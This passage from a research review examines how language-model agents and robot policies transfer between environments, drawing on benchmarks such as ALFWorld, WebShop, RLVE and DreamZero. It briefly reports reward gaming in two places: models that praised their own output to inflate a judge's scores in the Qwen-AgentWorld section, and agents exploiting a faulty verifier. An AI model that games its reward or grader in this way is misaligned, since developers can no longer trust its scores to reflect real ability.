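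This is only weak evidence against the explanation. A score of 1.3% is one game out of 80, so ALFWorld could not have revealed a further loss. The BabyAI training added 5 points, compared with 25 in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, so it may have changed the model too little to cause the same harm. Liu and Sjoqvist trained each model once and did not test the 7B model or WebShop, where the large fall occurred. They suggest instead that BabyAI teaches an agent to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld task that required an apple, their agent opened the fridge, found no apple, took a potato and got stuck trying to heat and cool it.

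### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The agents kept most of their skill in the first environment, losing 2 points on average and at most 9. They forgot far less than the agents in the earlier NetHack and robot-arm experiments.

In 15 of the 20 pairs, agents trained in both environments scored lower in the second than agents trained there alone. Over all 20 pairs, they scored 2.3 points lower on average. The largest shortfall was on BabyAI, where an agent trained first on ALFWorld reached 75.59, compared with 88.79 for one trained only on BabyAI. These results do not support the paper's claim that performance in the second environment was equal or better. Earlier training gave no general benefit in final scores. The slightly negative average transfer could be due to chance, since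 the paper does not report how much scores vary between repeated training runs. Final scores also do not show whether the agents learned the second environment faster.

The table shows the harm from BabyAI in the sequential runs. It gives the 7B model's WebShop score before and after BabyAI training, grouped by what the model had learned first.

| Earlier training | WebShop before BabyAI | WebShop after BabyAI |
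|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 10.25 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 23.00 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 25.68 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 44.36 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 86.38 |

Training on BabyAI caused little loss in agents that had already trained on WebShop or a related search task. It did the most damage to skill that came only from the model's general knowledge or from less closely related environments. Training order also affected performance in unseen environments. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.00.

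Finally, Xi and colleagues trained one agent on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments, and others on the five environments in sequence. Both approaches worked well overall and ended with similar results, though the agents trained in sequence forgot somewhat more of ALFWorld and SearchQA. All of these agents had trained in every test environment, so the results show that one model can learn all five, but not how well it would do in an environment it hadn't seen.

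### A study in which other environments mostly got worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and found mostly losses. The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two versions of it as starting points:

- The **RL start** had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%.
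- The **supervised start** learned to imitate recorded runs. For every 19 actions from expert runs on SciWorld, the data had 3 from ALFWorld and 1 from WebShop.

They then trained each version in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others, with three training runs per combination. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the last four saved versions of each agent. The RL start did not learn SciWorld, so its later scores there are missing.

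| Start and further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL start | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| then ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | |
| then WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | |
| then Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | |
| Supervised start | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| then ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| then WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| then Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
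| then SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

When agents were tested outside the environment used for their further training, success fell in 16 of 18 cases, by 6 points on average. The two exceptions were small gains on Sokoban.

Many of these falls, though, are losses of earlier training rather than failures in a new environment. The RL start had already been trained on WebShop, and the supervised start had been trained on runs from every environment except Sokoban. Performance fell in five of the seven cases where the agent had never trained in the test environment. The largest of these five falls was the RL start's drop on ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% after further training on WebShop.

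### Which training environments did least harm

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that go with smaller losses. They ranked the training environments by how well the resulting agents did in each of the others, then added up the ranks, so a lower total means better transfer. They compared these totals with state richness and planning complexity. State richness is the amount of information in an observation, which they measured by its number of characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of finding a sequence of actions that completes the task. They measured it by the average length of runs by the supervised starting model, before further training, and counted each failed run as 50 steps.

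| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average run length | Rank total, supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training on SciWorld or Sokoban, which both rate fairly high on observation length and run length, did the least harm. WebShop has long observations but short runs, and the reverse is true of ALFWorld. Realism did not seem to matter. ALFWorld's household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks, yet agents trained on ALFWorld succeeded on 10.0% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 13.0% for agents trained on Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles.

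An agent might also retain more because it learned less in training. Sokoban training added 36 points, compared with 61 for ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues therefore doubled the training on Sokoban, which raised the gain to 68 points. Sokoban still had the best rank total across both starts, but the longer training lowered the supervised start's success rate on SciWorld from 13.0% to 9.7%, slightly below that of the ALFWorld agent.

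Four environments are too few to establish that either property matters, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative. With the RL start, training on ALFWorld ranked as high as training on Sokoban. The measure of planning complexity also combines the effects of long plans and frequent failure. If success rates were about the same as in the main tests, a successful run would have taken about 7 steps on Sokoban and 8 on WebShop. Sokoban's higher average would then come almost entirely from the agent's failures.

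### Adding irrelevant text to observations

To test state richness more directly, Liu and colleagues lengthened observations by inserting random sentences irrelevant to the goal, a method they call state information augmentation. In ALFWorld, these sentences describe extra objects, such as a cracked bowl. In WebShop they are advertisements and trivial product details, and in Sokoban they describe objects outside the walls. The tasks, rewards and effects of actions stay the same.

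The amount of added text has to suit the environment. For the RL start, Liu and colleagues added about 25 sentences per observation in ALFWorld but only one or two on a WebShop product page. Too little text had no noticeable effect, and too much made the task hard to learn. They recommend adding more until success in the training environment clearly drops. For the supervised start, they added text to only half of the runs.

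The table gives the average success rate in the environments not used for the further training. The calculated change comes from applying the paper's formula to its success rates.

| Start and training environment | Before training | Ordinary training | With added text | Calculated change | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL start, ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% | +20% | +32.6% |
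| RL start, WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% | +22% | +35.5% |
| RL start, Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% | +30% | +42.5% |
| Supervised start, ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% | +7% | +7.0% |
| Supervised start, WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% | +33% | +33.4% |
| Supervised start, Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% | +6% | +5.7% |

For the RL start in the first row, the paper's table lists a gain of 32.6%, while its text gives 7.0%, which is the figure for the supervised start. The gain calculated from the success rates is about 20%. The paper's other two gains for the RL start are also too high, but those for the supervised start are correct.

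Added text therefore helped in all six comparisons, though by less than the paper reports for the RL start. It mostly reduced the harm from training and did not produce positive transfer. In 14 of the 15 individual tests, the agent still did worse than before the further training. But with the RL start, adding text lowered success on Sokoban, from 14.0% to 11.2% after ALFWorld training and from 12.8% to 11.0% after WebShop training.

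Liu and colleagues regard the experiment as causal evidence for state richness. It shows that the added text caused the improvement, but the text was random as well as long. Random sentences may keep an agent from relying on the exact wording of an observation, much as varied backgrounds in Procgen force an agent to identify the relevant features. Testing fixed sentences of the same length would help separate the effect of randomness from that of length.

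### Supervised warm-up and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also compared the relative change in success after the same further training from the two starting points, which shows how supervised training affects later losses.

| Further training | Tested on | In the supervised data? | Change, RL start | Change, supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
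| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −20% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12% | −31% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |

With a supervised start, performance fell less in environments that the supervised data covered and more on Sokoban, which the data left out. This suggests that supervised training helps preserve the skills it covers but worsens the loss of others. The evidence for the second effect comes only from Sokoban, where all success rates were between 9% and 14.1%, so a difference of a few points is large in relative terms.

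The third row uses the success rates from the paper's main results, 15.2% for the RL start and 30.5% for the supervised start. The paper's comparison of the two starts instead lists 10.8% and 17.8%, which would mean falls of 69% and 54%. These lower figures are probably a copying error. Three of the paper's tables have the higher figures, and the lower ones also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for the opposite direction, from WebShop to ALFWorld, with 10.8% for training without added text and 17.8% with it. The higher figures make a stronger case for supervised warm-up than the one made in the paper.

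Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that wrote actions without reasoning first. These agents sometimes did better than reasoning agents in the environment they were trained in. On Sokoban, agents with the supervised start reached 74.8% without reasoning and 49.8% with it. In other environments, agents without reasoning usually did worse. After training on ALFWorld, agents with the supervised start succeeded on 1.0% of WebShop tasks without reasoning and 30.5% with it. All but one of the exceptions were on Sokoban, where agents trained on WebShop did better without reasoning, whichever start they had.

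Liu and colleagues think that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that suit only its training environment. The raw success rates support a large benefit from reasoning in many pairs. But the paper's summary percentages are unusable because they include falls in success rate of more than 200%, when the largest possible fall is 100%.

### Opposite results for the same pair of environments

Both studies trained agents on ALFWorld and tested them on WebShop, with opposite results.

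| Model | WebShop before | WebShop after ALFWorld training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.30 | 21.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.59 | 34.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL start | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised start | 38.3 | 30.5 |

The Llama model's earlier training is probably part of the reason. Its original success rate on WebShop was near zero, and the RL start reached 34.4% through 20 steps of practice there. After ALFWorld training it was still at 15.2%, above the original level, so the model forgot part of a recently learned skill. The Qwen models had no recently learned WebShop skill to forget. The supervised start fell by 8 points instead of 19, which also suggests that the form of the earlier training affects the size of the loss. But later training does not always cause such a loss. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model fully on WebShop and then on ALFWorld, its WebShop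 score fell only from 86.50 to 85.99.

The choice of model may also matter. Even within the Qwen family, the 3B and 7B models changed in opposite directions in 6 of the 20 environment pairs. Neither study trained both Qwen and Llama under the same conditions, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the model.

Different scoring methods are another possible cause. Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes, while WebShop in the other study gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. The 7B model's initial score of 28.59 must include partial credit, because no whole number of successes in 1,600 attempts would produce it. An agent that learned on ALFWorld to finish its tasks might buy a roughly suitable product more often, which would raise its average score even if it made no more perfect purchases. Publishing both measures for the same runs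 would show whether scoring explains the difference.

The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues listed the valid actions at every step in all their environments and showed the agent only its last few observations. Xi and colleagues gave the agent the full history and listed valid actions only in BabyAI. The Llama model had a list in both training and testing, so a missing list can't explain its drop in performance. Other details of the prompt could still matter, since agents can come to depend on the exact names of actions. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes agents that were finetuned on recorded runs and kept trying to "click" in WebShop after the researchers renamed the action "press", even though the instructions allowed only the new names. In ALFWorld, an agent kept using an old command after repeated error messages.

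*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports a partial remedy. Its training method shows the agent the same task through two interfaces and penalizes it for choosing differently between them. The method made an existing agent robust to renamed WebShop actions, but only when an added program translated the names during use. An agent that sees a misleading name directly still makes mistakes. Neither of these studies tested whether action names affect transfer from ALFWorld to WebShop.

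The turn limit is a less likely cause. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every test, and Liu and colleagues allowed 15 on WebShop. Each limit was the same before and after training, so it can't reverse the result on its own. It could matter if ALFWorld training made the agent explore for longer, since Liu and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps per ALFWorld task. But by the earlier estimate, a successful WebShop run took only about 8 steps, so a limit of 15 left some room for longer exploration.

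### What small models and few environments leave open

All these models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models might keep more of their general ability during training, or they might learn behavior specific to the training environment more thoroughly. The two Qwen models show no trend with size. Their average gains in unseen environments were almost identical, but training on TextCraft improved the 7B model's results there and worsened the 3B model's, while training on BabyAI did the opposite.

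The training method could matter as much as the environment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. CAST adds a separate score for each action, based on a solver's calculation of how many moves the agent still needs to win. An action earns 1 if it brings the agent one move closer, 0 if it makes no progress and a negative score if it makes the puzzle harder. The paper reports zero-shot transfer to ALFWorld and WebShop. Liu and colleagues had found that ordinary GRPO training on Sokoban lowered success in both, but they used another model and trained on one game instead of three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring.

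The two main studies cover seven environments between them and share only two. An average over such a small set depends heavily on which environments the researchers include. Without BabyAI as a training environment, for example, the 7B Qwen model's average gain in unseen environments would be 5.1 points instead of 3.4. Because the environments differ in many ways at once, neither study can show which differences cause an agent to fail.

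## How the number and variety of environments affect language-model agents

To test whether training in more environments makes an agent better in unseen ones, experimenters have to increase the number of training environments while keeping the total amount of training the same. Otherwise the extra training could explain any gain. Cobbe and colleagues ran this test with game levels. The main studies of transfer between text environments had too few environments for it, but researchers can now generate problems from hundreds of simpler environments.

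### More environments with the same amount of training

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of 400 environments for language models. Each environment has a question template, a program that fills it in to generate random problems of a chosen difficulty, and a verifier that scores the answer. The tasks include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an antiderivative. The model answers each problem once and cannot run code, so the suite trains reasoning but not the choice of successive actions in a changing environment.

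The experimenters randomly chose 50 environments for testing and took 50 problems from each. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, with the same training setup each time. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. They ran this experiment on four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. For all four, accuracy in the 50 unseen environments rose with the number of training environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of fresh problems does not explain the lower accuracy of models trained on fewer environments.

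This is direct evidence that the number of environments matters, but it has two limits. Zeng and colleagues used only one set of each size, so the results for the smallest sets depend on which environments they contain. The test environments were also a random sample from the same suite as the training environments. The paper calls this an out-of-distribution test, but it resembles picking a fifth warehouse at random from those the company already owns.

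Another test used six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic, which were less similar to the training environments. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving with further reasoning training. Training the model on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49. The new training also used different problems and set their difficulty differently, so the number of environments may account for only part of the gain.

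The difficulty rule works separately in each environment. Training starts at the easiest level. Whenever the model solves at least 90% of problems at the hardest level, the program adds a harder one, and it drops the easiest once the range reaches a set width. After 400 training steps, the hardest level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. Zeng and colleagues also trained the models on 256 environments with difficulty fixed at a range of 0 to 20, and the results were consistently worse than with the difficulty rule. A large collection of environments is therefore less useful if many of its problems are too easy or too hard for the model.

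### More varied solutions

Before reinforcement learning, developers often finetune a model on worked solutions. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared the benefits of using more environments and more varied solutions at this stage. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles from either 16 or 399 RLVE environments. One, six or twelve teacher models wrote the same total number of solutions. They then trained the finetuned models with reinforcement learning on Enigmata, a different suite of puzzles, and gave them 64 attempts at each puzzle in a held-out Enigmata set.

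Using twelve teachers instead of one raised the share of puzzles solved at least once by about 18 percentage points. Increasing the number of environments from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point with twelve teachers. These results suggest that extra environments add little to supervised training once the solutions are varied enough. They do not contradict the RLVE result, because Zeng and colleagues varied the environments used in reinforcement learning itself.

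The researchers also selected solutions directly for variety. A program labels the steps of each solution and records their frequency, order and position as a list of numbers. To build a diverse set, it groups solutions with similar lists, then repeatedly picks the solution in each group that is farthest from those already chosen. To build a similar set of the same size, it takes solutions from a single dense region.

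They finetuned one version of OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each set and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. On 321 RLVE environments that the supervised data had left out, the version with diverse solutions led by 16.9 percentage points in coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The reinforcement learning covered all 384 environments in the test, including those 321. The result therefore shows that the choice of supervised examples affected what the model could do after the same reinforcement learning in those environments, but it does not show zero-shot transfer to unseen ones.

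Across all 384 environments, the diverse version solved 1,133 problems that the other version missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. Adding the problems that both solved, as reported in the paper, gives totals of about 2,300 for the diverse version and 1,220 for the other, so the diverse version solved nearly twice as many.

The size of this lead depends partly on the comparison, since the similar set was narrow by design. On three public collections of solutions, the researchers' method raised average scores by 1.2% to 10.8% relative to random selection and four other selection methods. The OLMo3 result on RLVE also comes from a single training run per version.

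Zhang, Wu and Li suggest that diverse solutions leave more for reinforcement learning to work with. GRPO, as explained earlier, can learn from a problem only if the attempts earn different rewards. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both successes and failures is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Their average accuracy is the same, but with eight attempts per problem, the first model gets mixed results on 99% of problems and the second on none.

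Before reinforcement learning, the diverse version of OLMo3 had mixed results on 35 of 64 mathematics problems (54.7%) and the similar version on 30 (46.9%), although the diverse version was slightly less accurate. This difference of five problems is weak support for the explanation.

### Training across several attempts

An agent can also learn to explore a new task and use what it finds on the next try. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train agents to do this with LaMer, a form of meta-learning. A training trial works as follows:

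1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. It starts the same task again from the same initial state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. It has three attempts in all.
4. Training credits the actions in each attempt with the rewards of later attempts as well as their own.

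With the default settings, the return for an action in the first attempt is

rest of attempt 1 + 0.6 × attempt 2 + 0.6² × attempt 3.

Counting later attempts, as LaMer does, changes which behavior training favors. As an invented example, suppose an agent has two attempts to find a mug. Looking in the likeliest cupboard works 30% of the time on each attempt. Surveying the whole kitchen works 20% of the time on the first attempt but raises the chance to 90% on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts one attempt, so it favors the cupboard, 0.30 to 0.20. LaMer also counts success on the second attempt after a failed first, weighted by 0.6. The cupboard then scores 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43 and the survey scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.63, so training favors the survey.

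During deployment, the agent's weights stay fixed and only its prompt changes. The agent can use the record of a failure in its prompt to try something else, which was also the best policy in the earlier example with two doors.

Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four types of ALFWorld task: placing an object, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and heating one. They then tested it on two types it had not been trained on. The table shows success rates.

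| Training | Cool an object and place it | Place two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced positive transfer of about 15 points on both types, and LaMer added another 23 and 14 points, respectively. But the new tasks are set in the same kind of household and use similar commands, and cooling an object closely resembles heating one, so the test shows transfer only to new tasks within the same environment.

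On three other benchmarks, much of LaMer's advantage over the strongest ordinary algorithm in the study comes from its later attempts. In these benchmarks, the agents were tested on the same kind of task they trained on.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, up to three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
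| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On the first attempt, LaMer did worse in Minesweeper and WebShop. The ALFWorld results give one success rate per method and do not separate first attempts from later ones, so they do not show how large the lead would be with a single try. Many real tasks offer no second try from the same starting point. For example, a shopping agent that has bought the wrong product can reflect on the mistake but cannot return to the state before the purchase.

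As expected, agents with ordinary training tended to repeat the same sequences of actions, while LaMer agents kept more of the original model's variety and succeeded more often than that model. In Sokoban, agents that carried over only their written reflections succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for agents that carried over only the record of their actions and observations. LaMer used the same number of attempts per training update as ordinary training but took about twice as long, because the attempts in a trial must run one after another.

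### Predicting what an environment will do

Training a world model to predict how one environment responds could improve its predictions in another without helping an agent choose better actions there.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and phone apps. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning used only terminal data. A language-model judge compared each prediction with the real response and scored it out of 100.

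| Predicted environment | Before | After terminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen Team attributes the gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. Another possible explanation is that the model quickly learned what kind of answer scores well. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and most of the training reward came from a judge that applied the same five criteria as the test. The team had seen models praise their own output in their predictions to raise their scores, and it changed the scoring to prevent this.

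Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained world models jointly on three, four or five text environments, with 1,000 samples from each. Joint training mostly gave better predictions than separate training, especially in WebShop and the text adventures of TextWorld, but worse ones on StableToolBench, a collection of single tool calls. The total amount of training data grew with the number of environments. All the test environments were also in the training mixture, as they were in Xi and colleagues' five-environment study, so the experiment supports sharing one world model among known environments but does not test that model in an unseen one.

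They tested variety more directly by training world models on two sets of 4,000 SciWorld runs, one produced entirely by GPT-4o and the other by four different agents that contributed 1,000 runs each. They let agents act inside each world model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the agent's normal one. The mixed data helped the world model with agents that had contributed no training runs, raising their average ratio from 0.83 to 0.91. The ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for the weak GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

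In the same study, GPT-5 predicted ALFWorld's next response exactly 35% of the time without examples in the prompt, the lowest rate of seven models, but as an agent it completed 91% of the tasks, the highest rate. GPT-4o-mini predicted 45% of responses and completed 8% of tasks. Exact matching penalizes harmless differences in wording, which may explain GPT-5's low score. The result does not contradict the earlier theorem on world models, because an agent need not be able to write down everything its policy contains.

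Some evidence suggests that learning to predict can improve a model's performance as an agent. After training a model to predict single responses, the Qwen Team tested it as an agent without further finetuning. On three benchmarks in domains that the prediction training did not cover, its scores rose from 53.6 to 64.9, from 39.8 to 49.4 and from 62.3 to 71.3. The team reported these figures itself and compared the model only with its earlier version. A comparison with a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on other reasoning problems would show how much of the gain comes from learning to predict.

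Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train the same model to act and predict at once. Their method, PaW, uses the agent's own attempts, which already contain the response to every action. It gives prediction a weight of

1 − average return / highest possible return,

so an agent that earns a quarter of the possible return on a task has a weight of 0.75 for prediction there, and one that earns the full return has a weight of 0. PaW uses only the responses to actions about which the agent was relatively uncertain, and it reduces the influence of unpredictable details such as random product codes.

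Adding PaW to GRPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3 and 4 points. The agents were trained and tested in the same environments, so these results show better learning there but do not measure transfer to other environments.

### Training agents in simulated environments

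A good world model can also replace real environments with simulated ones, which gives an agent many more to train in. The Qwen Team used its largest world model to simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a platform on which agents handle email, schedules, files and code. The team started from a few real recordings, then varied the initial files and accounts, reworded the requests and combined goals into longer tasks. An agent trained in these simulations improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

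OpenClaw was new to the world model, but the agent had practiced on simulated versions of it before the test. The experiment therefore shows transfer from simulation to the real platform, not to a kind of environment missing from the agent's training. The team varied the simulator but not the number of simulated environments. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, little better than before training.

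Agents that use software tools also needed more than ordinary simulated training. On two benchmarks with real tools, such training changed their scores from 32.4 to 31.5 and from 21.5 to 24.6. The scores reached 36.1 and 33.8 when the team instructed the simulator to create varied difficulties that exposed the agent's weaknesses, such as errors and withheld intermediate results.

For search, the team invented 1,000 consistent fictional worlds, so the agent could not answer from memory. The simulated search results contained hints but not full answers, so the agent had to open the pages. On real web search tasks that required filling in a table, the agent's score for correct and complete entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps. This second agent learned to open fewer pages because real search results often contained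 enough information.

### Whether environments are the bottleneck

Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) that agents will generalize only if developers greatly expand the range of environments in which they train. They define an environment as a set of executable rules that determines which actions are possible, what each action changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. In WebShop, for example, developers would create a new environment by changing the site's commands or checkout process, provided that an agent could detect the difference by interacting with the site. They would not create one by recording more runs of the same requests or writing more requests for the same site.

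Their argument rests on four premises:

- A general agent has to cope with rules it has not met before.
- Current language-model agents train in a narrow set of environments and often fail when the rules change.
- More runs and more tasks under fixed rules mainly improve performance under those rules.
- When the rules vary, one fixed strategy no longer works, so the agent has to learn to infer the rules from its experience.

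The second premise is consistent with the earlier results on renamed commands. The third is consistent with Xi and colleagues' finding that transfer was much stronger within an environment than between environments, although their 7B agent transferred search skills from SearchQA to WebShop.

The fourth premise is the weakest. An agent benefits from adapting to varied rules only if its training lets it gain from exploration. The earlier analysis by Ghosh and colleagues implies that an agent that has memorized its training environments gains nothing from exploring them. LaMer improved results on unseen tasks by changing how the agent learned while keeping the training tasks the same. Zhang, Kong and colleagues accept that better learning methods have to accompany new environments, so environments are one of several bottlenecks.

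The strongest experimental support is also less direct than it appears because, by the definition in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, much of it concerns new tasks rather than new environments. RLVE has 400 kinds of problem, but in all of them the model reads a question, gives one answer and receives a score, so they could be described as 400 families of tasks under a single set of rules. The 4,000 OpenClaw simulations likewise vary mostly in their starting conditions and goals.

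Adding environments can also help little or do harm. In the comparison by Zhang, Wu and Li, 383 additional environments brought almost no benefit when twelve teachers supplied the solutions. Training on BabyAI made the 7B Qwen model much worse at WebShop. Good environments also take a lot of work to build. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of theirs by hand after finding that language models had trouble writing unambiguous questions and reliable verifiers without human help. An agent trained with a faulty verifier would learn to do whatever the verifier wrongly rewards.

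A more decisive experiment would apply RLVE's design to tasks that take many steps. It would train agents on increasing numbers of environments with different commands and dynamics, keep total computation fixed, and test the agents in environments that other developers built.

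## Robots moved to new places, to new bodies and from simulation to hardware

A robot's policy may have to transfer from familiar places to new ones, from one body to another, or from a simulator to hardware. Many trials combine two of these changes, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Most of the policies below learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a planning program steering a robot through a task. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded motions from the camera images.

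### New places

The usual standard of comparison is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. Its developers started from a network pretrained on images and text, then trained it further to output robot motions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that VLAs like π0.5 have transferred to new places through demonstrations of specific tasks in hundreds of environments. Many comparisons use π0.5-DROID, a version trained further on DROID, an open collection of recordings of a seven-joint research arm called the Franka Panda.

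Ye and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, compared π0.5 with their own DreamZero. DreamZero is a world action model, which predicts the robot's next motions together with a video of what its cameras will see. It builds on a network that had learned to generate video from web footage, and it controls the robot as follows:

1. From the instruction and the latest camera images, the model generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching motions.
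2. The robot carries out the motions.
3. The real camera images replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so errors in the video do not build up.
4. The model generates the next 1.6 seconds.

The training data came from about 500 hours of demonstrations on the AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed robot, in 22 environments, including homes, shops and offices. The tests used four robots in four environments in a different geographic area, with unfamiliar objects. Each model made 80 attempts at ten tasks from the training data and 80 at ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The baselines were π0.5 and NVIDIA's own VLA, GR00T N1.6, both trained further on the same 500 hours. The table gives average task progress, which includes partial credit.

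| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA, with earlier training on other robots | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without that earlier training | Near 0% | Below 1% |

Partial credit can make a policy look more useful than it is. A similar test on a Franka arm used 20 tasks absent from DROID, with two attempts at each. DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed only 9 of the 40 attempts, while GR00T completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3. If DreamZero and π0.5 were equally good, a difference of at least six successes would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

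DreamZero failed mostly because its video model predicted the wrong course of events, which the robot then carried out. The VLAs with earlier robot training often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Ye and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted to picking and placing, the dominant behavior in their training.

Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, used far less data and trained a separate small policy for each of three skills. People recorded 23 hours of demonstrations in 424 environments, using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached. Besides the camera image, each policy receives the point in space where the gripper should touch the object. During training, software works out this point from the moment of contact in the recording. During use, a person or a vision-language model marks it in the first image.

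The experimenters tested the policies on a Stretch 3, a mobile robot, without further training.

| Skill | Training environments | Test | Person marks the point | Model marks the point | With up to 10 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 289 | 25 new objects in 5 new scenes, 250 trials | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Open | 87 | 10 new doors and drawers, 100 trials | 81% | 80% | 91% |
| Close | 48 | 10 new doors and drawers, 100 trials | 96% | 97% | 98% |

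For the retries, a language model used images to classify attempts as successes or failures. Most of the remaining failures occurred because it classified a failed attempt as a success. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials of a longer task, fetching coffee beans from a cabinet. It often opened the door only partway and then hit it while reaching for the bag.

The 250 picking trials precisely measure performance in those five scenes, but five scenes are a small sample of the places where a robot might work.

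On a Franka arm in one fixed setting, the picking policy lifted new objects in 81% of 100 trials, compared with 25% for π0.5-DROID. Both systems received the same description of each object, but the comparison favors the picking policy, which specializes in the one skill tested, over π0.5, which accepts many kinds of instruction. The contact point may also explain much of the lead, since removing it lowered success at closing doors and drawers from 96% to 58%.

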